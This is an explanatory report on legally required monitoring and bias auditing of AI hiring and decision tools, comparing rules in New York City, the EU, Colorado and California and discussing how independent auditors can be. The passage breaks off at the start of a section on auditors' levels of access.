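# Mandatory Monitoring and Auditing of Deployed AI Systems: Finding Bias and Compliance Failures and Correcting Them

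## What a mandatory AI audit is and where the law requires one

A mandatory AI audit is a legally required check of an AI system, usually one that an organisation already uses to make or shape decisions about people. Employers use such systems to sort job applications, lenders to score borrowers, and public bodies to handle claims for benefits and permits. A system can reject one group more often than another without anyone intending it, and a person who is refused sees only that one decision. A few legislatures have therefore required organisations to check for such patterns or have someone independent do it. As of December 2026, most of the duties in these laws have yet to begin.

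### Basic terms

An *audit* checks a system or an organisation against stated criteria at a given time and ends in a reported finding. A supermarket chain might hire an outside firm in March to examine the program that filters its job applications, and get the report in April. *Monitoring* is the continuing collection and analysis of data on a system in use. Between audits, the chain's own staff might count how many applicants the filter rejects each week.

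In a *bias audit*, the auditor compares how a system treats or affects different groups of people. The auditor usually calculates each group's selection rate, the share of its applicants the system picks, and divides it by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If a filter passes 40% of men and 30% of women, the impact ratio for women is 0.75.

A *compliance failure* is a breach of a legal duty that applies to the use of an AI system, and it need not involve bias. In New York City, for example, employers must tell candidates about an automated screening tool at least ten business days before using it. An employer that gives three days' notice has broken the rule even if the tool is unbiased.

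The *provider* develops a system and puts it on the market, like a software company that sells a credit-scoring program. The *deployer* uses the system in its own work, like a bank that runs the program on loan applications. A bank that builds its own program is both. Both terms come from the European Union's AI Act of 2024 (current wording in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Americans tend to call the provider the "developer" or "vendor". New York City makes the deployer responsible for the audit, while the EU makes the provider responsible for monitoring, using data that comes partly from deployers.

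*Corrective action* is anything an organisation does to end, limit or repair a failure. For example, an employer might lower a cut-off score and reconsider the people the old one excluded. The AI Act separately defines two of the strongest measures. A recall takes a system back from deployers or disables it, and a withdrawal stops it from reaching new deployers.

### Why a check before release is not enough

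A test before release describes a system as it stood on one day, with the data the developer had. A deployer may later use it on quite different people. A résumé filter tuned on applicants for office jobs in one city may end up sorting warehouse applicants in another. The data also change over time, which engineers call drift. After a wave of layoffs, many good candidates have gaps in employment, and a filter that treats a gap as a warning begins to reject them.

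Settings matter because the deployer often chooses them. Suppose a tool scores applicants from 0 to 100, and 50% of men and 48% of women score above 60, while 10% of men and 6% of women score above 80. With the same applicants, an employer that sets the cut-off at 60 gets an impact ratio of 0.96 for women, while one that sets it at 80 gets 0.6. The provider cannot determine in advance which ratio the tool will produce in use.

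The system itself also changes, because providers update it and some systems keep learning. The AI Act's definition of an AI system covers systems that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment".

Auditing a system in use adds evidence from its real decisions, as New York City's rules show. In *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection tells employers to base the audit on historical data, meaning records of the tool's decisions about real candidates. An employer using the tool for the first time may rely on other employers' records, and an auditor who finds too few records may use test data, with an explanation. The audit is valid for one year.

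### The audit cycle

Checking a deployed system properly takes eight steps, and the last leads back to the earlier ones.

1. Scope: the organisation works out which of its systems the law covers.
2. Auditor: it chooses someone to make the check and gives that person access.
3. Data: the auditor obtains records of what the system decided and, for a bias audit, of the groups to which people belong.
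4. Test: the auditor compares the results with the criteria and judges whether a difference is real or a matter of chance.
5. Monitoring: between audits, staff watch the figures for change.
6. Finding: someone reports a failure, and a rule fixed in advance, called a trigger, settles who must act and by when.
7. Correction: the organisation ends or limits the failure and repairs what it can.
8. Retest: the auditor or the staff measure again, since a correction can fail or cause a new problem.

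An organisation can carry out some of these steps and leave out the rest, and the laws allow for a good deal of that.

### The law in December 2026

The table summarizes the law in the three places whose laws have been debated most. "High-risk" is the AI Act's term for systems subject to its heaviest duties.

| Law | Who must check | What | How often | What must follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 (enforced since 5 July 2023) | Employers and employment agencies, through an independent auditor | Selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined | Every year | A public summary; no set action, whatever the result |
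| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring and education (high-risk rules from 2 December 2027) | Providers | Whether the system still meets the Act's requirements | Continuously, for the system's lifetime | Corrective action where needed; a report of any serious incident, normally within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts (high-risk rules from 2 August 2028) | Providers | As above | As above | As above |
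| Colorado, SB 26-189 (from 1 January 2027) | Nobody has to audit; deployers answer individual requests | The single decision that went against a person | When the person asks | An explanation within 30 days of the decision; correction of wrong data; human review where commercially reasonable |

#### New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year. The vendor may arrange the audit, but the employer is responsible for it. The employer must publish a summary that includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the rates and ratios for each group, and the number of people whose group is unknown.

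According to the department's guidance, Local Law 144 "does not require any specific actions based on the results" of the audit. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.6 and changes nothing has complied with it, but may still have broken federal, state or city law against discrimination. A separate body, the city's Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city's anti-discrimination law. The audit therefore works indirectly, by making public a figure that a rejected candidate, a journalist or the commission might use.

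#### The European Union

The AI Act has a wider reach. It treats some systems as high-risk because they are used for purposes listed in Annex III, including hiring, education, access to essential services and law enforcement. Others are high-risk because they are part of products regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the first group and 2 August 2027 for the second.

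The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the two original deadlines. It postponed the rules for Annex III by sixteen months and those for Annex I by twelve. According to the preamble, this was because the technical standards and the national supervisory authorities were late. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, lists only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania as having fully notified the Commission of their contact points, with three more countries awaiting a final national decision.

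The postponement covers Chapter III, sections 1 to 3, which contain the test for what counts as high-risk, the requirements for such systems, and the duties of providers and deployers. The rules on monitoring after sale (Article 72) and reporting serious incidents (Article 73) are in Chapter IX. Under *Article 113* as amended, the whole Act has applied since 2 August 2026 except for the parts the article lists, and Chapter IX is not among them. Before the change, the European Commission had told providers to expect incident reporting from August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital regulation, therefore records both articles as in force for providers of AI in most Annex I products. The older text had delayed "the corresponding obligations" for those products until August 2027, but the Omnibus deleted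 that phrase.

The two articles bind hardly anyone yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists general-purpose models, prohibited practices, transparency and AI literacy as subjects of enforcement since 2 August 2026, but not monitoring. Article 72 requires a provider to evaluate whether a high-risk system still meets the requirements of Chapter III, but neither those requirements nor the test for "high-risk" applies yet. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system reached the market before the start date for Chapter III, the Act's duties, other than its outright prohibitions, apply only if the system's design changes significantly on or after that date. This clause covers every high-risk system on sale in December 2026. A cautious provider would start monitoring now, but an authority probably could not penalise anyone for waiting.

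The same clause will matter long after 2027. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, as warning that a hiring system sold before 2 December 2027 "may remain outside the AI Act indefinitely" unless its maker substantially alters it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, told Soares that the delay gives companies a reason to rush their riskiest systems to market. Both spoke in April 2026, before the text was final. The final preamble supports their concerns, since it extends the exemption to later copies of the same type and model, provided that the first copy reached the market in time and the design stays the same. Systems meant for public authorities are not exempt indefinitely, and their providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030. For other systems, the size of the gap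 depends on what authorities accept as a "significant change". Makers revise AI products often, so a strict reading would bring many of them under the Act within a year or two.

The Omnibus also made bias testing easier, with immediate effect. Deployers, and providers of systems outside the high-risk class, may now process sensitive data such as ethnic origin where that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The new article does not require them to do so.

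#### Colorado

Colorado's 2024 AI Act, SB 24-205, was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, but it never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed and replaced it, on 14 May 2026. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), from the Washington privacy advocacy group EPIC, lists the requirements that the new law removed. It removed the duty of care, under which developers and deployers would have had to take reasonable steps to avoid algorithmic discrimination. It also removed the duty to report to the attorney general and the requirements for deployers to run a risk management programme and carry out impact assessments, which are written studies of a system's likely effects on people.

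Supporters of the repeal objected chiefly to the original act's cost and complexity. Polis had complained of a "complex compliance regime" when he signed it, and industry pressed the point for two years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) recounts that the AI company xAI then sued to block the act, and that the attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the case. xAI argued that parts of the act violated constitutional guarantees of free speech and equal protection, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the suit. The replacement passed both houses by an overwhelming majority. PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes the replacement most favourably, as a shift of attention from the technology to the real-world outcomes of AI systems.

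That account is right about individual outcomes. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must disclose that it uses an automated system in decisions on matters such as jobs, loans and health care. A person harmed by a decision can get an explanation, have wrong data corrected and ask for a human to reconsider. These rules do not require anyone to count results by group. A reviewer who rereads one rejected application at a time has no selection rates to compare, and may uphold a hundred refusals that each look sound but together amount to discrimination. The critics therefore have the better argument about detection. EPIC also objects that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue under the new law.

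The supporters' case is stronger on what the old duties would have achieved, since nobody ever saw them in practice. Discrimination also remains illegal in Colorado. The new law divides liability for it between developer and deployer according to fault, and voids contract terms that would shift that liability to someone else. A careful company therefore still has a reason to test its systems, although the law no longer requires it to.

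The argument is now about the attorney general's detailed rules, which had a public hearing on 26 October 2026. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. EPIC and two consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

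*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares California's regulations on automated decisions with Colorado's law, which takes effect on the same day. California's rules cover fewer systems, because they apply only where a business decides without real human involvement, but they give people more rights. The business must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it. A business is exempt from this requirement for a hiring tool that it uses only to assess ability to do the job, if the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. The business would have to test the tool for bias to rely on this exemption with any confidence.

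## Deciding which systems must be audited

In New York City and Colorado, the organisation that uses a tool decides for itself whether the law covers the tool. In the EU, the provider usually decides. The answer depends on what kind of decision the tool is used for and how much its output influences that decision. An employer knows when it is hiring, but it may have only a vague idea of how much its recruiters rely on a tool's score.

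### Making an inventory

An organisation can work out its position in four steps.

1. List every tool that scores, sorts, filters or summarises people. Include features inside larger programs, such as a ranking function in the software that stores job applications.
2. Record what each tool produces (a score, a rank, a label, a summary), at what stage, and who looks at it.
3. Record how much weight the output carries: whether a cut-off removes people before anyone reads their application, what else the reader sees, and how often staff decide against the tool.
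4. Apply the legal test of each place where the tool is in use, and write down the conclusion, the reason and the date.

The third step needs evidence from real decisions, because official weights can mislead. Suppose an employer ranks applicants by a total that gives 30% weight to the tool's score, 35% to experience and 35% to a written task, each marked out of 100. The tool has the lowest weight, but it largely decides who comes first if its scores run from 20 to 95 while nearly everyone gets between 70 and 75 for experience and for the task. The tool can then move an applicant's total by 22.5 points, and each of the other marks can move it by only 1.75.

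The inventory also goes out of date whenever a vendor updates the tool or a manager moves a cut-off. Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires deployers to keep compliance records for at least three years. These may include version numbers and change logs, so deployers there will need much of the inventory's information anyway.

### Four legal tests

New York City's law covers tools that use machine learning or a similar statistical technique to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that, under the city's rules, a tool does this only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, has more weight than any other factor, or overrides a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgement. The law therefore doesn't cover a company that uses AI to analyse candidates' voices and body language but gives two other factors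 the same weight. The rules don't specify whether "weight" means a factor's official percentage or its real effect on the decision, and the two can point in opposite directions.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reads "employment decision" broadly, to include screening at any stage. However, the law protects only people who have applied for a specific position or are up for promotion, so an employer can use an unaudited tool to search a bank of résumés and decide whom to invite to apply.

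Colorado's law covers a tool if its output "materially influences" a decision about a job, a loan, housing or another listed subject. The output must be a more than trivial ("non-de minimis") factor in the decision, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people. The law exempts clerical uses and tools that only summarise or organise information for a human. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that this test is easier to meet than the one in the repealed act, which covered only systems that were a "substantial factor" in a decision.

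The statute's implementing rules may have raised the threshold for coverage again. In August 2026 the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two readings of "de minimis". The first exempts an output only if its effect is "trifling, trivial, or incidental", while the second exempts any output that is not a substantial factor, which brings back the repealed wording. The interim draft of October adopted the second reading, and Crenshaw welcomed the choice on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce.

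Under both readings, a score or rank about a person was presumed to have influenced the decision if the decision-maker reviewed it and the decision agreed with it. Crenshaw objected that this confuses correlation with causation, since a trained reviewer may reach the same conclusion independently. The objection is logically sound, but the deployer could rebut the presumption, for instance by showing that the reviewer had studied substantial other information and had the authority to decide differently. It makes sense to ask the deployer for that evidence because only the deployer holds it.

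The attorney general adopted the final rules on 19 November 2026. According to Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a recruitment newsletter, the presumption now applies once the employer has reviewed the score before or during the decision. If agreement with the outcome is no longer a condition, removing the phrase the Chamber disliked has widened the presumption.

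Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists recruitment systems, including those that filter applications or evaluate candidates, so a hiring tool is high-risk unless an exemption applies. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it performs a narrow procedural task or only prepares for a human assessment. The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work.

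The fourth test binds only US federal agencies. The White House Office of Management and Budget's Memorandum M-25-21, of April 2025, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum lists access to employment among the interests covered. Agencies had a year to introduce minimum safeguards for such systems, including testing before use and monitoring afterwards.

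### One résumé ranker, three uses

Suppose three employers use a program that reads applications and ranks the applicants by predicted suitability. One interviews the top 50 and rejects the rest without reading their applications. Another gives equal weight to the rank, a test score and a work sample. A third has recruiters read every application in full and uses the rank only to set the reading order. The table shows how each test would probably treat the three uses. The last column assumes that the employer is a federal agency.

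| Use of the ranker | New York City | Colorado | EU | US federal agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only criterion | Covered | Covered | High-risk | High-impact |
| One of three equal factors | Not covered | Covered | High-risk | Arguable: is it "a principal basis"? |
| Sorting aid | Not covered | Presumed covered if recruiters see the rank; the employer may rebut this | High-risk, because the ranker profiles people | Probably not high-impact |

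Of the four laws, only New York's requires an independent bias audit of a hiring tool every year, and it has the narrowest scope.

California's rules set a still higher threshold, applying only where no human is really involved. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a human reviewer counts as involved if they know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The rules would probably not cover the second and third employers.

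The third use is also the least stable. Suppose 400 people apply, and the recruiters plan to read every application but stop after 120 because they have filled their 20 interview slots. The tool's ranking was the only factor in rejecting the other 280, so New York's first condition arguably applies. An inventory should therefore record how far down the list people actually read.

### The missing audits in New York

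The best evidence on how employers use this discretion comes from *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by researchers at Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports. They recruited 155 Cornell students to act as job seekers and look for the required audit report and notice to candidates. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, the students searched 391 employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked everything the students found and emailed employers to ask about anything the search had missed.

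The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City at the time, 14 (about 5%) had published audit reports and 12 (about 4%) had published notices. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both documents in a form that met the researchers' understanding of the law.

The sample was drawn at random from a pool of employers that was not typical of the city. Most were companies that had hired Cornell graduates or ranked among the top 100 providers of internships, so the pool favored professional jobs. It also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot search, which probably raised the rate. However, the students may have missed some notices, because they never submitted an application and could not see those that employers send only to applicants.

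The study does not show that 95% of employers were breaking the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such a tool, or may have correctly decided that its tool falls outside the three conditions. Others may not have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have paid for an audit and kept it private on legal advice. Some may have posted the report where nobody could find it. A notice may also seem to be missing because employers are allowed to send it by email or post. Some of these employers are in breach and some are not, but an outsider cannot tell which, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

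Whether the law applies depends largely on the employer's own reading of it. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and nobody outside those companies could check. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York City. Another had published an audit with a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law did not cover its tool.

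Withholding an audit can even be cheaper than publishing it. A published impact ratio below 0.8 might help a rejected candidate sue, whereas the fine for having no audit is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day and applies only if someone complains. The city's complaint procedure calls for the name and type of the tool, which a candidate who received no notice is unlikely to know. When the study appeared, its researchers knew of no complaints.

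### Who controls the system

Deciding which systems to audit is harder when several companies supply parts of one system. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (Sharma and Molamohammadi, 2026) reviews research on hiring software and the laws that apply to it. Vendors design the algorithms but see little of how employers use them. Employers choose the settings and carry most of the legal responsibility, but cannot inspect the algorithms. Job platforms may hold the applicant data an audit needs, with no duty to share it.

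An invented case shows how two vendors can each miss a failure that appears when their products are combined. One vendor supplies a parser, which turns a résumé into fields such as "degree" and "years of experience". It fails to recognise the degree on 4% of résumés from group A and 30% from group B, whose members more often studied abroad. A second vendor's ranker gives a low score to anyone without a degree. An integrator combines the two into one product, and the employer rejects everyone with a low score. If half of the correctly read applicants pass in each group, the selection rates are 48% and 35%, and group B's impact ratio is 0.73. The ranker's vendor found no difference between the groups because it tested on correctly read résumés, and the parser's vendor measured only overall accuracy.

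An audit of the ranker alone would miss the problem. New York requires an audit of "the tool", and Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that the term is unclear when a parser, a ranker and a cut-off work together. The safest approach is for the inventory to treat everything between the application and the decision as one system, and to record who maintains each part and who can change each setting.

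Sharma and Molamohammadi go further, arguing that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system, even if all of them cooperated. That seems too strong a claim about detecting a gap between groups. An employer that knows who applied, who passed and which groups they belong to can calculate the 0.73 without examining any of the components. Their argument is much stronger for finding the cause, because tracing the gap to the parser requires records from at least two vendors, and New York doesn't oblige vendors to help.

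Colorado spreads the duties more widely. A developer must tell deployers about a tool's known limitations and any material updates. The maker of a component also counts as a developer if it designed or marketed the component for such a system, but a maker that does not know where its component ended up is exempt. The Colorado Department of Law noted in August that the statute does not explicitly address tools that an outside company runs for the deployer. It asked for comments on who should have the deployer's duties when a staffing agency operates the tool and an employer relies on the result.

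### Self-classification or a public register

The main argument for letting organisations classify their own tools is that they know how they use them. The same ranker can determine every decision at one company and almost none at another, so a regulator's list of products would misclassify it at one of the two. A list would also need constant updating. Self-classification spares companies the cost of auditing tools that hardly matter. *Null Compliance* also concedes that a narrow scope may encourage employers to rely less on their tools.

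The company with the most to lose from a bad audit result decides whether the system is audited. *Null Compliance* therefore recommends covering any system that produces a score or ranking from job seekers' data, however the employer uses the output and whatever technique the system uses. Employers would file their audits in a common repository, in a consistent format. All three uses of the résumé ranker would then need an audit. This adds a cost for the employer that only uses the ranking to sort résumés, although an employer that gets so little from the ranking could stop using it.

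A register of exemptions would cost less. The AI Act as passed in 2024 required a provider that considers its listed system exempt to document the reasons and enter the system in a public EU database. If New York employers had to file a similar entry, naming the tool and why it falls outside the law, a missing audit would no longer be ambiguous. An employer that used a tool without an audit would either have claimed an exemption that others could challenge or, if it filed nothing, be in breach. Someone would still have to check the claims against records of real decisions, but according to *Null Compliance* the city's law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative.

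## Choosing an auditor and giving the auditor access

Once an organisation finds that the law covers one of its tools, an auditor has to examine it. The auditor needs enough access to find problems and enough independence to report them, but few auditors have both.

### Four kinds of auditor

| Auditor | Independence | Access | Cost | Power to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | Low: managers control its pay and promotion | Potentially everything | Staff time | Only with the employer's permission |
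| Paid outside auditor | Partial: the company usually chooses and pays | Whatever the contract grants | A fee for each audit | Often limited by a confidentiality agreement |
| Regulator | High, though politics and budgets can constrain it | Whatever the law lets it demand | Public money | Set by law |
| Uninvited researcher or journalist | High | Usually only what any member of the public can see | Grants, newsroom budgets or volunteers' time | Broad |

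The names for these groups vary. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) uses "third-party" for regulators, journalists and non-profits, because the audited organisation did not hire them. American bills often use the same term for a firm hired by the audited company.

Internal staff can look at a system every week, but they can't overrule managers who like the result. *SB 813* (2026), a state bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a flight-booking program that American Airlines opened to other airlines in the 1980s. Auditors found that the program put American's own flights at the top of the results even when they were longer or more expensive. The airline's president told congressional investigators that this advantage was the reason for building the system, so management would have learned nothing new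 from an internal audit.

People outside a company can embarrass it into investigating its system, even if it never invited them to audit it. In 2020, according to the same analysis, Twitter users noticed that the site automatically cropped photographs in a way that favoured white faces over Black ones, and Twitter later confirmed it. The users could spot the pattern because anyone could upload a picture and see the result. Outsiders cannot test a résumé filter this way because rejected applicants see only their own rejections. Regulators can overcome this problem where the law lets them demand records, and in the EU they will also have the power to order corrections.

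### When the audited company chooses and pays

New York City lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor. The city's rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The audit fee does not count as a financial interest.

A company that chooses and pays its auditor can influence the result. Suppose an audit firm has 20 clients, each paying $30,000 a year, and finds that one client's tool has an impact ratio of 0.6. If the firm reports this, the client leaves and the firm loses $30,000 a year. If the firm finds a way to report 0.85, it keeps the client but risks exposure, which would lose it all 20 clients, or $600,000 a year. On these figures, reporting 0.6 has the lower expected cost only if the chance of exposure is above 5%, and the chance is probably lower than that where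 nobody rechecks audits.

The audit firm can make the results look better without inventing numbers, by choosing a different period for the data or a different way of grouping applicants. Even if every auditor is honest, companies can shop around for the most lenient one, and strict auditors will lose business.

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible safeguards for an auditor's independence. Lawmakers could forbid auditors to sell other services to the companies they audit, make them liable for false assurances, standardise the criteria, or have the government select the auditor. Lam and colleagues accept a paid auditor as independent if the safeguards are rigorous, as is normal in finance. All six authors have ties to BABL AI, a company that performs such audits, so they have a stake in that conclusion.

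### The experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited company chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year field experiment in Gujarat, India. Scholars of AI auditing often cite it. Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly emissions audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

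The economists worked with the state's pollution regulator and randomly placed 233 of 473 plants under new rules. The other 240 carried on as before. For the plants under the new rules:

- the experimenters assigned the auditor at random;
- a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee;
- independent engineers returned to some plants and repeated the measurements, a procedure known as back-checking;
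- in the second year, the auditor's pay also depended on accuracy.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported about 7% of plants as over the limit, while the back-checks found that 59% were. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as legal when it was not. Some auditors worked for plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, which shows that the terms of the work mattered as well as the auditors' character.

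Plants under the new rules also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reductions. Because the experiment introduced the rules together, it can't show how much each one contributed.

### What carries over to AI

New York's employers choose and pay their auditors, as Gujarat's plants did under the old rules, so an AI auditor has the same reason to please a client. Back-checking could be cheaper for a bias audit than for an emissions test, because a second auditor can repeat the calculation on the same records and expect exactly the same ratio, whereas emissions vary from day to day. However, the second auditor would have to draw the records from the employer's systems, because repeating the calculation on a file the employer prepared would not reveal missing applicants.

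The effect on conduct is less likely to carry over. Gujarat's regulator had a legal limit to enforce and could shut down plants that broke it, so a polluting plant risked closure if its auditor reported honestly. New York's audit law doesn't require employers to act on a low impact ratio. Honest auditors there might produce more accurate summaries, but employers might not change their tools unless a lawsuit or bad publicity pressured them to.

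Random assignment also requires a pool of interchangeable auditors. Measuring soot is a standard task, but auditing a résumé ranker takes different skills from auditing a medical chatbot. In a letter quoted by the California committee, the state's Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations called today's AI auditing ecosystem "virtually non-existent". A regulator could begin with hiring tools, where the calculation is simple and New York has already created a small market for audits.

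### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills meant to build up such a market. One of them, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. Its text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open a public registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. An audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. A bias audit that only calculates selection rates may not be covered, because it examines results rather than controls.

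Registered auditors must follow several rules on independence:

- They may not have a financial, business or other interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not, by itself, count.
- They may not evaluate their own work, such as a control they designed for the company.
- They may not assign a person who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
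- The individuals conducting the audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.

An earlier version would have barred auditors from working for the company for 12 months after the audit. The final text lets an auditor join the company a week after signing the report, and the prospect of a job may influence what the auditor writes. Licensed accountants count as meeting the independence rules if they follow their own profession's standards.

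The auditor must give the company a report that covers the results, possible remedies for each deficiency, and any material gaps in the evidence or access. AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish the report or send it to the state. The agency can investigate an auditor after a complaint and then remove the auditor from the registry. The act also protects an audit firm's employees from retaliation if they report misconduct, which is especially important because few other people will see the work. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations, in *AB 1405* (2025), reported that the agency estimated an earlier version of the bill would cost it $5 million to $10 million a year.

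The other law, SB 813, creates a kind of senior auditor, the "independent verification organization". According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating organisations with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These organisations may accept a market-rate fee from the company they assess, but the fee must not depend on the result, and the company must not control their conclusions.

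Neither law makes audits compulsory. SB 813 says explicitly that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to undergo one, and its sponsor's press release, the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, describes the framework as voluntary. A company might still volunteer to prepare for lawsuits, because if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that it was audited to a recognised standard is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. Under an early draft, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), courts in certain lawsuits would have presumed that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care, unless the injured person proved otherwise.

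California's legislators had tried to require independent audits before. The Assembly committee lists bills on advanced models, health care and companion chatbots whose early versions included the requirement. Amendments removed it from some, and Newsom vetoed another bill that had contained it. As of July 2026 no such requirement had become law. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, to what standard, and with what accountability. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told CIO Dive that the two laws were a "first step" towards a system with more required or expected audits. That seems fair. The state has started with the supply of auditors because legislators hesitate to require audits before there are auditors, and firms have little reason to train auditors before there is demand for them.

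Illinois legislators instead passed SB 315, which would require the largest developers of advanced models to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have access to all reasonably necessary materials, the state attorney general could read the report, and the developer would have to publish a summary. According to the California committee, the Illinois governor had signalled an intention to sign the bill.

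None of these laws adopts the Gujarat reforms. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, and nobody routinely repeats the auditor's work. The closest proposal to Gujarat's central fund comes from the AI company Anthropic. The committee reports that Anthropic's 2026 policy framework suggests government or pooled funding for evaluators.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI), promising to hire outside auditors even though no law requires it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The committee is a useful safeguard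 if the auditor can bring it findings that managers would rather hide.

On 3 December the companies agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by the end of the month, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledge is voluntary. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the auditors also have no deadline for finishing.

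The accord bears only indirectly on bias. The risks Mascellino lists are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems, and an auditor could check all of these without comparing results for men and women. The auditors may also start work before there is a standard to audit against, because the deadline for hiring them is a month before the companies' 31 January 2027 deadline for putting minimum standards for their controls in place.

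### Auditing against fixed criteria

Lam and colleagues propose a *criterion audit* to ensure that auditors have a standard to judge against. An independent outsider determines whether a system meets the requirements of a law or other framework, using a published list of conditions that evidence can settle. For example, a condition could be that the employer has a record of every applicant the tool rejected between January and June, because two competent auditors should reach the same answer. They might disagree about whether the employer takes fairness seriously, so that would not work as a condition. Lam and colleagues also want auditors to have standard training and accreditation, and at least part of the result to be made public.

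A pass means only that the system meets the listed conditions, so a tool with an impact ratio of 0.6 could pass an audit against New York's requirements.

The auditor can test the system directly or verify tests that the company has already run. Lam and colleagues prefer verification because it is more efficient when the company has its own testing team, and because auditors then don't have to judge their own tests. They acknowledge that direct testing protects better against rubber-stamping. Rubber-stamping seems the more serious risk when the company also pays the auditor, because the company then decides what to test and what to hand over. A sensible compromise is for the auditor to verify most of the company's tests and repeat a few, without telling the company in advance which ones.

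### Levels of access

How much an auditor can find depends on what the company lets the auditor see. In the earlier example, the hiring product's parser misses many foreign degrees, which leaves group B with an impact ratio of 0.73.

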